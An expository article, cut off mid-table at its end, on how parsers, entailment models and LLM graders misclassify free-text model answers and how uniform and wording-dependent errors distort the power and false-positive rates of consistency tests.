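# How errors in extracting and judging free-text answers affect tests of a language model's consistency

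## From a written answer to a category that can be tested

A consistency test checks whether rewording a question changes a language model's answers. The model generates text by randomly sampling each word or part of a word from a probability distribution, so the same question can get a different answer each time. Testers therefore ask the question in two wordings that should mean the same thing, collect many answers to each, and compare the two sets statistically. Auditors use these comparisons to find out whether a model's medical or legal output depends on trivial details of phrasing.

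When the answers are free text, an extractor has to turn each one into a category, such as "yes" or "no", before they can be compared. The extractor may be a few lines of code or a second language model, and it makes mistakes. The test uses only the categories, so it treats a misread answer the same as a real change in what the model wrote.

### Two wordings, two samples

In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great, and then asked about "R.A. Fisher" (the caption to their results also has "a great man" in place of "great"). Across 168,700 answers to each wording, the model said "yes" about 87.0% of the time to the first and 94.8% to the second.

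Suppose a tester asks a model "Should secondary schools start later in the morning?" (wording A) and "Should the school day start later in the morning at secondary schools?" (wording B), and samples 2,000 free-text answers to each. Suppose also that the model is perfectly consistent, so the chance that an answer means "yes" is 0.70 under either wording.

The two samples will still not match exactly. At a rate of 0.70, 2,000 answers will include 1,400 "yes" answers on average, but a given sample will typically be about 20 above or below that. Because of this sampling noise, asking once with each wording can't show whether the rewording has an effect. As Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, a difference between two single answers may come from the model's randomness rather than the rewording.

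The null hypothesis is that both samples come from the same distribution, which here means that the "yes" rate is the same under A and B. The test calculates the p-value, which is the probability that noise alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one in the data. If the p-value falls below a threshold the tester fixed in advance (usually 0.05), the tester rejects the null. Rejecting a true null is a false positive. With 2,000 answers per wording, a gap of about 2.8 percentage points is enough to reject the null, and two samples from the consistent model will differ by at least that much about one time in twenty.

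Power is the probability of rejecting a false null hypothesis. If the true "yes" rate under B were 0.75 instead of 0.70, the test would detect the difference about 94 percent of the time, but only about 29 percent of the time if the rate were 0.72.

A test can reject the null hypothesis because of a difference that has no practical importance. Acharyya and colleagues consider the dots in "R.A." such a difference, so they widen the null so that a new wording passes if its "yes" rate matches that of at least one wording in a set the user considers equivalent. The plain null of equal rates is enough for the school question, because its rates are equal by construction.

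Testers mostly rely on one of two statistics. One compares category frequencies, here the share of "yes" under A with the share under B. The other pairs answers across the wordings and counts how often both answers fall in the same category. The share of pairs in which the category changes is called the flip rate. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show in *Compared to What?* how easily a flip rate misleads on its own. DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9 percent of its answers when they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and 14.1 percent when they only paraphrased a sentence.

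The same caution applies to the school question, where a random answer to wording A and a random answer to wording B agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Two random answers to wording A agree just as often, so this seemingly low rate is not evidence that rewording changed the model's answers. An agreement rate therefore needs a repeat baseline, which is the rate of agreement between answers to the same wording. Rauba and colleagues include this comparison in their test. They score how similar the answers to one prompt are to each other and to the answers to the other prompt. They then shuffle the answers between prompts to see how often chance alone produces as large a difference between the two sets of scores.

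### Three kinds of extractor

Comparing the raw text would avoid the extractor, but it would find differences nearly everywhere. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o the same questions ten times with its randomness setting at zero. On one task, picking the humorous edit of a band or film title, the model chose the same option in all ten runs for 95.2 percent of the questions, but its full text was not identical across the ten runs for any question.

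The oldest kind of extractor is the parser, fixed code that searches an answer for a category label. Often the tester asks the model to finish with a set phrase, such as "Final answer:", and a regular expression (a search pattern) extracts what follows. Models do not always follow the format. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) tested this method on 36 models and found that Llama-3 70B broke the format in over 60 percent of its answers to open-ended mathematics problems. A parser can also misread what it finds. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes one in public use that takes the last number after a set phrase and assumes that a full stop marks the decimals, so it misreads numbers written the German or French way.

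For the school question, a simple parser might look for the first "yes" or "no". Given "There is no good reason to keep the early start", it would record "no", although the answer means "yes". Mathur, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Answers to Yes-No Questions in User-Generated Content*, collected 4,442 replies to yes/no questions on Twitter. Among the replies that meant "yes", 13.42 percent contained a positive keyword and 11.98 percent a negative one. Asked whether it is all right to read a book at a bar, one person replied "Sure, if you don't mind getting beaten up", which means "no". Chatbots are probably more explicit than people on Twitter, so the proportions will differ, but a keyword search can misread their answers in the same way.

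An entailment model takes two texts and classifies the first as implying, contradicting or being neutral towards the second. The tester pairs each answer with a statement such as "Secondary schools should start later" and records "yes" for implication and "no" for contradiction. (The tester can also run the model in both directions on two answers to judge whether they mean the same thing.) The model could plausibly misclassify an answer such as "Sleep researchers say that schools should start later, but the cost to working parents outweighs the benefit", because the first clause nearly repeats the statement and the verdict comes only in the second.

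A grader is a language model with instructions to name the category. In *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026) used one, which they call a parser, to extract answers from replies to travel questions, including yes/no questions such as whether one place lies south of another. They checked 720 of the yes/no extractions by hand and found 96.54 percent correct. Graders handle unusual phrasing far better than keyword searches do. They typically make mistakes on answers that don't commit to either side, such as "A later start would give teenagers more sleep, and sleep matters. Bus companies and parents would have to rearrange their mornings." A grader that can choose only "yes" or "no" may well record this as "yes", though a careful reader would probably record it as no answer.

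### Content and correctness

All of these examples code answers by content, meaning which answer the model gave. Much of the literature instead codes them by correctness, meaning whether the answer matches a reference. The school question has no reference answer, so it can only be coded by content. Where a reference exists, the choice affects what a consistency test can find. Suppose a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia under wording A and Melbourne under wording B. Coding by content detects this change, but coding by correctness misses it because both answers are wrong.

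Some auditors compare mean correctness before and after a paraphrase, but *Say It Another Way (2025)* warns that a non-significant difference does not mean the model is insensitive to paraphrasing. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, paraphrasing changed the models' predictions, but right answers became wrong about as often as wrong ones became right, so the mean barely changed.

If a yes/no question has a known answer and every response commits to one side, coding responses as "yes" or "no" gives the same information as coding them as "correct" or "incorrect". The two codings are no longer equivalent when some responses are refusals, because a refusal and a wrong "no" may both count as "incorrect".

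Scoring correctness also adds a second step that can fail. The extractor must find the answer and then match it to the reference, and "2.00" may fail to match "2$". Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues measured the two steps separately. When Gemma-3 27B answered questions about a given passage, the parser found nearly every answer, but measured accuracy was 28.7 points lower than under a grader whose labels agreed with human labels 97.5 percent of the time. The matching step accounted for the entire gap. Such errors matter for tests that reword prompts. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts disappeared when a grader replaced rigid scoring.

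A validation study can judge extraction and correctness separately. For *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean exam benchmark, three annotators first judged whether the parsed answer preserved what the model had written, with a separate label for responses that contained no complete answer. They then judged correctness twice, once from the full response and once from the parsed answer. *xFinder* (2024) also treats extraction as a separate task, with "No valid answer" as one possible result.

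### What the true category is

The true category of an answer is the one that careful human readers assign to it without knowing which wording of the prompt produced it. The recorded category is the one that the extractor assigns, and the extractor makes a mistake when the two differ. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) states the usual assumption that human judgement is the truth and that humans either agree or resolve their disagreements by a protocol fixed beforehand. This assumption is harmless for an answer that opens with "Yes" and argues for "yes" throughout.

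Hedged answers are harder to categorize because classification schemes treat them differently. "Yes, provided the buses can be rescheduled" is "probably yes" on the five-category scheme of Mathur and colleagues, which separates conditional answers from unconditional ones. It is "yes" under the three-category guidelines in *Interpreting Indirect Answers to Yes-No Questions in Multiple Languages* (2023). Neither scheme is wrong, but what the extractor should recover depends on which one the tester chooses.

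The categories also need to cover refusals. *IssueBench* (2025), a test of political slant in writing assistance, uses five degrees of stance and a separate class for refusals, which held 60 of the 500 responses in its human-labelled set. Responses that contradict themselves need a category too. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), a manual inspection attributed 47 percent of parsing failures to responses with several incompatible answers. A human reader can't tell which answer is meant either, so the sensible true category is "no answer given". Whether the scoring program then guesses, drops the response or counts it as wrong is a separate decision, called the fallback rule.

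So the readers need a written rubric. The one in *Judging the Judges* (2024), for coding by correctness, settles small cases on which two readers could disagree. If the reference answer is "December 20", then "December" is incorrect, while "December 20, in Paris" is correct unless the extra detail is false. When the rubric doesn't cover a case, readers make up their own rules. Three people coded the stance of 200 model responses for *Framing the Narrative* (2026), and one annotator's ratings were consistent with a habit of choosing "neutral" whenever a response hedged or declined to take a position.

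Researchers also have to measure how often the readers agree with each other, because agreement varies a great deal. The two annotators for *IssueBench* differed on 14 of 500 responses. Mathur and colleagues report a kappa of 0.68 for their tweets, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For *Beyond Polarization* (2026), four graduate students sorted 40 statements into "oppose", "neutral" and "support", and all four agreed on 37.5 percent of them. On material like that, an extractor's label that differs from one reader's may match another's, so counting every difference as an error would overstate the extractor's error rate.

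### Sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J

Return to the school question, and suppose for simplicity that every answer commits itself, so that the true category is always "yes" or "no". Under each wording the 2,000 answers then divide, on average, into 1,400 that truly mean "yes" and 600 that truly mean "no". Two numbers describe how the extractor handles them:

- Sensitivity is the share of the true "yes" answers that the extractor records as "yes".
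- Specificity is the share of the true "no" answers that it records as "no".

Youden's J combines the two:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A perfect extractor has a J of 1, and one that flips a fair coin has a J of 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. A negative J means that the extractor tends to get the categories backwards. If there is a third category, such as "no answer given", two numbers are not enough, and the tester needs a misclassification matrix, a table of the probability of each recorded category given each true one.

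Accuracy, the share of all answers that the extractor records correctly, is a poor substitute for J. In the school example, 70 percent of the answers mean "yes", so an extractor that records "yes" for everything is right 70 percent of the time. Its sensitivity is 1 and its specificity is 0, so its J is 0, as it should be for an extractor whose output doesn't depend on the answer. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) describe a less extreme case in *Balanced Accuracy*, in which two graders looked for policy violations in a set where 8.3 percent of the responses contained one. The second grader had the higher accuracy, 0.90 to 0.85, but the first had the higher J, 0.61 to 0.49, because it caught far more of the violations.

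An extractor's sensitivity and specificity do not depend on how common "yes" is, as long as the answers within each category stay equally easy to read. But they can change with the wording of the question. If wording B leads to longer or more roundabout replies than wording A, the extractor's sensitivity may differ between the two, even though the true "yes" rate is 0.70 under both.

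## Classification errors that affect every wording alike

In the simplest case, called uniform error, the extractor has the same sensitivity and specificity under both wordings. Epidemiologists call this nondifferential misclassification. It makes any real difference between the wordings look smaller, but it does not make a consistent model look inconsistent. Statisticians worked out most of the theory between the 1950s and the 1980s, largely for medical studies and population surveys that misclassified some people.

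### How the recorded rates follow from the true ones

Suppose the extractor for the school question has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. Its misclassification matrix has one row for each true category, and each row adds up to 1:

| True category | Recorded as "yes" | Recorded as "no" |
|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| "no" | 0.05 | 0.95 |

A recorded "yes" is either a true "yes" that the extractor read correctly or a true "no" that it misread. If 70 percent of the answers to wording A truly mean "yes", the recorded rate is

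0.90 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.645

The same rule works for any number of categories. Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues (2004), in *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data*, write it as

qᵢ = Σⱼ pⱼ πⱼᵢ

where pⱼ is the share of answers whose true category is j, πⱼᵢ is the probability of recording such an answer as i, and qᵢ is the share recorded as i.

Now suppose the rewording does change the model's answers, so that the true "yes" rate is 0.70 under wording A and 0.60 under wording B. The recorded rate under B is 0.90 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.56. The true gap is 10 percentage points and the recorded gap is 8.5.

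The ratio of the two gaps, 0.85, is Youden's J. Rearranging the sum above gives

recorded rate = (1 − specificity) + J × true rate

The first term is the same for both wordings, so it cancels when the tester subtracts one rate from the other:

recorded difference = J × true difference

*Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies* (Gullen, Bearman and Johnson, 1968) starts from this formula, which it takes from earlier work on disease surveys. The formula assumes that the error rates are the same in both populations and that nobody is assigned to the wrong population. The second assumption holds automatically in a consistency test, because the tester knows which wording produced each answer. When it fails, the recorded difference shrinks further. In the paper's example, with half the people in each group and every error rate at 10 percent, the recorded difference was 64 percent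 of the true one, compared with 80 percent if only the disease had been misclassified.

The recorded gap has the same direction as the true gap as long as J is positive. But the formula describes averages, and a single sample can still exaggerate the gap. With 2,000 answers per wording, the recorded gap in the school example varies by about 1.5 points from sample to sample, so it will exceed the true 10 points in about one sample in six.

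The tester can't work out J from the recorded rates. Swartz and colleagues plot all the combinations of true rate and error rates that produce a recorded rate of 0.60, and the true rate can be anything from 0 to 1. Similarly, a recorded gap of 8.5 points could come from a true gap of 10 points with a J of 0.85, or one of 17 points with a J of 0.5.

### Why the false-positive rate stays the same

The chi-square test, the usual test for a table of counts, compares the count in each cell (here, each combination of wording and category) with the count expected if the rates were the same under every wording. The tester squares each difference, divides the square by the expected count and adds up the results. With two wordings and two categories, this is equivalent to comparing the two "yes" rates as described earlier.

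In 1954, Bross examined how misclassification affects this test. One of his examples was a mental health survey that classifies people by questionnaire because there are too many for psychiatrists to diagnose. Chua (1983), in *Response Errors in Repeated Surveys with Duplicated Observations*, summarizes Bross's finding that if the same classification system is used for both samples, ignoring the errors leaves the false-positive rate unchanged but drastically reduces the power.

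The false-positive rate stays about the same because the test estimates the common "yes" rate from the recorded answers. If the true rate is 0.70 under both wordings, the recorded rate is 0.645 under both. The recorded rates are wrong, but they are equal, so the null hypothesis still holds. With 2,000 answers per wording, the gap needed for rejection rises from 2.8 to 3.0 percentage points, and a consistent model will still exceed it about one time in twenty.

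This protection does not extend to goodness-of-fit tests, which compare one sample with a fixed distribution. Mote and Anderson (1965), in *An Investigation of the Effect of Misclassification on the Properties of X2-Tests*, studied two patterns of error, one in which every kind of mistake was equally likely and one in which observations were misclassified only into neighbouring categories. According to Chua, they showed that tests that ignored the errors had a higher false-positive rate and less power than tests modified to allow for them. Magis (2005), in *On the influence of misclassified data on results of goodness of fit*, also found goodness-of-fit tests very sensitive to misclassified observations.

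This problem can arise when a tester labels the answers to wording A by hand, finds a "yes" rate of 0.70, and then tests whether the extractor's rate for wording B equals 0.70. Even if the model is perfectly consistent, the extractor will record a rate of about 0.645 for wording B. With 2,000 answers, the test would wrongly conclude that the rates differ more than 99 percent of the time. To avoid this, the tester needs to run both sets of answers through the same extractor.

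Assakul and Proctor (1967), in *Testing independence in two-way contingency tables with data subject to misclassification*, extended the analysis to tables with any number of rows and columns, which covers several wordings and several categories. They showed that misclassification leaves the false-positive rate unchanged if row errors are independent of column errors, and they showed how to calculate the loss of power. They also showed how to calculate the change in the false-positive rate when the errors are not independent. In a consistency test the rows are the wordings, which the tester knows without error, so the independence condition is met when the same misclassification matrix applies to every wording.

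The errors on different answers also have to be independent. They are for a parser that reads each answer separately, but may not be for a grader that receives fifty answers in one prompt. Correlated errors increase the variance of a recorded rate. In a formula that Chua reports from Hansen, Hurwitz and Bershad's (1961) study of census interviews, the part of the variance that comes from errors is multiplied by 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the sample size and ρ is the correlation between any two errors. With 2,000 answers, a correlation of only 0.001 triples that part. If errors are correlated and the tester grades the two wordings in separate batches, the test will understate the noise and reject too often.

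### Comparing the effect across questions or models

Testers often ask whether rewording affects one question or model more than another, as well as whether it has any effect. Classification errors that affect every wording alike can make the effects seem to differ when they don't.

Chua describes a general result by Korn (1981) for tables with three or more dimensions, such as wording by answer by question. It implies that uniform error preserves the hypothesis that wording makes no difference within any question. But it does not, in general, preserve the hypothesis that wording has the same effect on every question, if the tester measures the effect by an odds ratio. (The odds of "yes" are the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no", and the odds ratio divides the odds under one wording by the odds under the other.)

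The school question has a true odds ratio of 1.56. Suppose a second question has the same odds ratio but far fewer "yes" answers, with true rates of 7.6 percent and 5 percent. With the same extractor, the recorded odds ratios would be 1.43 for the school question and 1.27 for the second. Given enough answers, a test would indicate that the rewording affects the two questions differently. *The effect of misclassification in the presence of covariates* (1980) describes the same problem in epidemiology, where even unbiased misclassification tends to distort how much an association appears to vary between groups.

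Measuring the effect in percentage points avoids this problem, because uniform error multiplies every gap by the same J. This doesn't help if J differs between models. An extractor with a J of 0.85 on one model's answers and 0.70 on another's would turn equal gaps of 10 points into gaps of 8.5 and 7 points, even if it treated both wordings alike for each model.

### How many more answers the test needs

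For a threshold of 0.05 and a power of 80 percent, the number of answers needed per wording is approximately

n = 7.85 × [q_A(1 − q_A) + q_B(1 − q_B)] / (q_A − q_B)²

where q_A and q_B are the recorded "yes" rates. For true rates of 0.70 and 0.60, different extractors give these results:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Recorded gap (points) | Answers per wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 353 |
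| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 8.5 | 489 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 8.5 | 516 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 7.0 | 787 |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 1,562 |

The extractor in the running example raises the number of answers needed from about 353 to about 516, an increase of 46 percent. Most of the increase comes from the smaller gap, because the formula divides by the square of the gap and 1/0.85² is 1.38. The rest comes from the recorded rates being closer to 0.5, where sampling noise is greatest. That is also why the two extractors with a J of 0.85 need different numbers of answers.

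A tester who plans for a perfect extractor and collects only 353 answers per wording will have about 64 percent power instead of 80. With 2,000 answers per wording, the power to detect a rise from 0.70 to 0.75 drops from 94 percent to 81. A non-significant result is therefore weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, and with a J of 0.5 it may be almost no evidence.

Quade, Lachenbruch and colleagues (1980), in *Effects of misclassifications on statistical inferences in epidemiology*, warn that low sensitivity and specificity can have a "catastrophic effect" on the power to detect a change in a rate. They add that the effect may be dramatic if sensitivity and specificity change even slightly along with the rate. In the school example, if sensitivity were 0.93 instead of 0.90 under wording B, the recorded gap would fall to 6.7 points and the test would need about 827 answers per wording.

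Using known error rates to convert the recorded rates back into true ones does not restore the test's full power. Gullen and colleagues argued that it does, and that investigators could therefore avoid collecting more data. Dividing the gap by J restores its average size, but it also divides the sampling error by J, so their ratio, which the test depends on, stays the same. A tester who overlooked this and treated the converted rates as if humans had labelled every answer would reject a true null about 11 percent of the time in the school example, instead of 5 percent.

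### An extraction check on two sets of arithmetic problems

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of nearly uniform error. It tests whether models had memorized GSM8k, a public benchmark of school arithmetic problems, by comparing each model's accuracy on GSM8k with its accuracy on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems of similar difficulty commissioned for the study. The comparison has the same structure as a consistency test, although the two sets contain different problems rather than two wordings of the same ones.

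Their parser took the last number in each response and required it to match the reference exactly. It marked "24.0" wrong when the reference was 24, and it often failed when a model added extra information after its answer. To measure the damage, Zhang and colleagues had human annotators extract the answers for 11 models. Four of them show the range:

| Model | GSM1k, human | GSM1k, parser | GSM8k, human | GSM8k, parser |
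|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.2 | 82.5 | 95.5 | 80.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 93.3 | 74.4 | 92.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 90.1 | 89.5 | 91.7 | 89.6 |
| CodeLlama 34B Instruct | 37.5 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 41.5 |

For Claude 3 Opus, the parser lowered the score by 12.7 points on GSM1k and 15.3 points on GSM8k. The gap between the two scores changed by only 2.6 points, the largest change among the 11 models. Opus scored 0.3 points lower on the new problems in GSM1k than on GSM8k with human extraction, and 2.3 points higher with the parser. Neither result suggests memorization, so the conclusion stands despite the large errors in the scores.

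The error was not perfectly uniform, because uniform error can only shrink a gap, and this gap of 0.3 points changed direction and grew. If the parser never marked a wrong answer as correct, it recognized about 87% of Opus's correct answers on GSM1k and 84% on GSM8k. With about 1,200 problems in each set, chance could just about explain that difference.

The parser's effect on scores varied much more between models than between the two sets of problems. It lowered Claude 3 Sonnet's scores by about 19 to 21 points but Llama 3 70B's by only about 1 to 2. Sonnet scored higher than Llama on both sets with human extraction, but far lower with the parser. A ranking of the models based on the parser would have been wrong, although the comparison between the two sets within each model was roughly right.

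Zhang and colleagues chose these 11 models for their high scores on GSM1k, so the check did not include the models whose scores fell most on the new problems, such as Yi-6B-Chat, which lost 8 points. Of the 11, only CodeLlama 34B had a large drop: 4.9 points with the parser and 4.7 with human extraction.

### Categories that share a label

With two categories and a positive J, a tester can always make up for uniform error by collecting more answers, but with three or more true categories, more answers may not be enough.

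Suppose that a grader with only the labels "yes" and "no" records 80 percent of the uncommitted answers to the school question as "yes". The misclassification matrix now has a third row:

| True category | Recorded as "yes" | Recorded as "no" |
|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| "no" | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| no answer given | 0.80 | 0.20 |

When answers move from one true category to another, the recorded "yes" rate changes by the share that moved times the difference between the two categories' entries in the "yes" column. That difference is 0.90 − 0.05, which is J, for a move between "yes" and "no", but only 0.10 for a move from "yes" to "no answer given".

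Suppose that under wording A, 70 percent of the answers mean "yes" and 30 percent mean "no", and that under wording B, 20 percent of all answers change from "yes" to "no answer given". The model's behaviour has changed a lot, but the recorded "yes" rate only falls from 0.645 to 0.625. The test would need about 9,100 answers per wording to detect this change with 80 percent power. If human readers labelled the answers with all three categories, about 90 per wording would be enough to detect the fall in "yes".

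If the grader recorded 90 percent of the uncommitted answers as "yes", their row would be identical to the row for "yes". The recorded rates would then be the same under both wordings, and collecting more answers would not reveal the change. Swartz and colleagues rule this out by requiring that each label be more likely for answers in its own category than for answers in any other. Under this condition, any move from another category into "yes" raises the recorded "yes" rate.

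That condition covers shifts between two categories at a time, but a combination of shifts can still cancel out. In the matrix above, if wording B makes 20 percent of all answers uncommitted, with about 17.6 percentage points coming from "yes" and 2.4 from "no", the recorded "yes" rate stays at 0.645. Some combination like this always exists when there are fewer labels than true categories, so the grader needs a "no answer given" label if the tester wants to detect changes in how often the model commits to an answer.

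Coding answers only as correct or incorrect merges all wrong answers by design. In the earlier example of the capital of Australia, suppose the model answers Canberra 60 percent of the time under both wordings, but Sydney falls from 30 percent under wording A to 10 percent under wording B, and Melbourne rises from 10 to 30 percent. A test of correctness cannot detect this change, however many answers the tester collects. If the tester records which city the model named, about 60 answers per wording are enough to detect it with 80 percent power.

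## Classification errors that depend on the wording

An extractor may have different misclassification matrices for answers to wording A and answers to wording B. This is wording-dependent error, which epidemiologists call differential misclassification. Unlike uniform error, it can make a perfectly consistent model look inconsistent, and it can also hide a real change in the model's answers. *Classifying COVID-19 hospitalizations in epidemiology cohort studies* warns of the same problem with diagnosis codes in hospital records, where errors related to a risk factor could bias results away from the null hypothesis.

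### How a wording can change the error rates

Suppose the extractor receives only the answer and not the wording that produced it. Its chance of recording "yes" then depends only on the text, and the recorded "yes" rate under wording w is

recorded rate = Σₜ P(t | w) × P(recorded as "yes" | t)

where t runs over all the texts the model might write. The wording appears only in the first factor. If rewording the question left the whole distribution of texts unchanged, the recorded rates would be equal, however bad the extractor was. A false gap can therefore arise only if the texts change in some way that affects the extractor but not the meaning.

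This argument assumes that the extractor is fixed and is not given the wording of the question. It fails if the grader's instructions include the question as the model received it, because the grader may then classify identical answers differently. It also fails if the tester uses one version of a grader for wording A and a later version for wording B.

In practice a new wording nearly always changes the texts. An answer may become longer or more hedged, or it may follow a different format, while its meaning stays the same. Suppose that the true "yes" answers to the school question come in two forms. Some open with a plain "Yes", and the parser records all of these correctly. The rest reach the same verdict in a roundabout way, and the parser records only 60 percent of those as "yes". If 75 percent of the true "yes" answers to wording A are plain, the parser's sensitivity is

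0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.90

If wording B raises the share of plain answers to 95 percent, sensitivity rises to 0.98 only because the mix of answer forms has changed. The parser handles each form the same way under both wordings.

The prompt can affect how often a parser fails and why. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025), models had to judge people who did or did not help others as "good" or "bad". For some models, the share of unparsable answers depended on the type of prompt. Llama 2 13B often added a long explanation that contained both keywords, so a keyword search could not tell which one was the verdict. *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* (2025) reports that the cause of failure also depended on the prompt when small models had to return details from clinical notes in a structured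 format. Failures to find any structured object in the output made up 45.5 percent of parsing failures under targeted prompts and 2.4 percent under open ones. Most of these failures to find an object came from endlessly repeating text.

A parser's error rate can also depend on the questions. The parser that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested failed on 5.2 percent of Llama-3 3B's answers to ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, and on 47.4 percent of its answers to the much harder MMLU-Pro. An error rate measured on one set of questions may therefore differ greatly from the rate on another, even for the same model and parser.

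Graders depend less on format, but they react to tone. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five graders that had to choose between a correct and an incorrect output. Expressions of certainty or uncertainty in the outputs changed the verdicts of all five. When the incorrect output contained expressions of certainty, the graders chose the correct one more often, which suggests that they preferred neutral phrasing. When both outputs contained the same kind of expression, some verdicts could still change, but in no clear direction. More capable graders were more robust, so current ones probably react less than those of 2024. The task also differed from naming the category of a single answer. Still, if one wording of the school question prompts more hedging than the other, a grader's error rates may differ between the two.

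Some wordings affect whether a model answers at all, as well as the form of its answer. In the cooperation study, another model more often refused to judge when the prompt described someone who did not help. A careful reader would classify a refusal as "no answer given", so this is a real difference between prompts, not an extraction error. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) describes a case that is easier to mistake for a wrong answer. Its mathematics prompt asks for the result in a box with the placeholder "ANSWER", and models sometimes leave that word in the box. The parser extracts the placeholder and marks the response wrong, although the model gave no answer. To test how much this depended on the prompt, the study ran six wordings on six models and reported accuracy, the rate of missing boxes and the rate of copied placeholders separately.

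*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found a similar problem in CyberMetric, a cybersecurity benchmark whose prompt also contains a placeholder. Of the ten models tested, two produced mostly empty outputs, one copied the placeholder and one continued the instructions instead of answering. All four gave valid responses once the placeholder was removed. In another benchmark, SecEval, an instruction to "select the correct answers" sometimes clashed with questions that seemed to ask for one option. Eight models gave a single option on 10.1 to 33.0 percent of the 927 questions that required several. The parser may well have read those responses correctly. The prompt had changed the models' answers, so a better extractor would not remove the difference.

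### The false gap

When the true "yes" rate is the same under both wordings, the recorded gap comes entirely from the extractor. Write p for the common true rate. The recorded rate under each wording is sensitivity × p plus (1 − specificity) × (1 − p), and subtracting one from the other gives

recorded rate B − recorded rate A = p × (sensitivity B − sensitivity A) − (1 − p) × (specificity B − specificity A)

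For the school question, let the true rate be 0.70 and the specificity 0.95 under both wordings. Let the sensitivity be 0.90 under A and 0.98 under B, as in the example of plain and roundabout answers. The recorded rate under A is 0.645, as before, but under B it is

0.98 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.701

The model is perfectly consistent, but the test sees a gap of 5.6 percentage points. How often it rejects the null depends on the number of answers:

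| Answers per wording | Chance of rejecting the true null |
|---|---|
| 100 | 14% |
| 200 | 22% |
| 500 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 76% |
| 2,000 | 97% |

A tester who set the threshold at 0.05 expects a false positive rate of 5 percent in every row. Collecting more answers, the usual remedy for noise, makes the problem worse because it measures the false gap more precisely. The p-value can't reveal the problem either, because it correctly indicates that the recorded rates differ. The mistake is to conclude from this that the true rates differ.

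The extractor in this example correctly classifies 91.5 percent of the answers to wording A and 97.1 percent of the answers to wording B. A tester who checked it on a mixture of both would see only the overall accuracy of 94.3 percent, which looks good by ordinary standards. Much smaller differences between wordings also matter in large samples. If the sensitivity were 0.90 under A and 0.92 under B, a test with 2,000 answers per wording would reject the true null hypothesis about 15 percent of the time.

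By the formula, a drop in sensitivity creates a larger gap here than an equal drop in specificity, because 70 percent of the answers mean "yes". A drop of 8 points in specificity alone would create a gap of only 2.4 points.

The size of the false gap also depends on whether sensitivity and specificity change in the same direction. If wording B makes answers clearer, both rise, and their effects partly cancel. An increase of 8 points in each would create a false gap of 5.6 − 2.4 = 3.2 points. But if wording B makes the extractor more likely to record "yes" whatever the answer means, sensitivity rises while specificity falls. The effects then add up, and a change of 8 points in each creates a false gap of 5.6 + 2.4 = 8 points. This could happen with a grader that tends to classify polite hedging as agreement.

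### Real changes that the errors hide

The same differences in error rates can cancel a real effect. Keep the sensitivities at 0.90 and 0.98, but suppose that rewording the school question lowers the true "yes" rate from 0.70 under A to 0.64 under B. The recorded rate under A is still 0.645, and under B it is

0.98 × 0.64 + 0.05 × 0.36 = 0.6452

Fewer answers mean "yes" under B, but the parser recognizes a larger share of them, and the two differences almost exactly cancel. With 2,000 answers per wording, the test would detect the true gap about 98 percent of the time if human readers labelled the answers, and about 91 percent of the time if the parser's errors were uniform, with a sensitivity of 0.90. With these wording-dependent errors, it finds a gap about 5 percent of the time, the same as for a consistent model.

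When the true rates differ, the recorded gap is the sum of two parts:

recorded gap = J under A × true gap + false gap

where the false gap comes from the earlier formula with the true rate under B as p. In this example the first part is 0.85 × (−6) = −5.1 points and the second is 0.64 × 8 = 5.1 points. With a smaller true change the result can even point the wrong way. If the true rate fell only from 0.70 to 0.67, the recorded rate would rise from 0.645 to 0.673.

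A non-significant result is therefore no safer than a significant one. If the error rates are the same for every wording and J is known, a tester can calculate the largest real effect that the extractor could have hidden. If the error rates depend on the wording, the tester needs to know them for each wording separately to set such a limit. Without them, even a very large sample with nearly equal recorded rates may hide a change of several percentage points.

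### Accurate annotators that give the wrong effect

Social scientists face the same problem when they use language models to code texts and then compare groups. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) show by simulation that the more accurate annotator can give the worse estimate. They simulate a study of whether a new antibiotic causes an adverse event, such as a rash, in which an annotator has to find the event in patients' notes. The treatment corresponds to the wording in a consistency test.

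They generated 10,000 patients, half of them treated, with

log-odds of the event = −1 + X₁ + X₂

where X₁ is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others, and X₂ is a second variable drawn from a standard normal distribution. The true effect of treatment is the coefficient on X₁, which is 1.0. Yang and Wang then compared three annotators:

| Annotator | Errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
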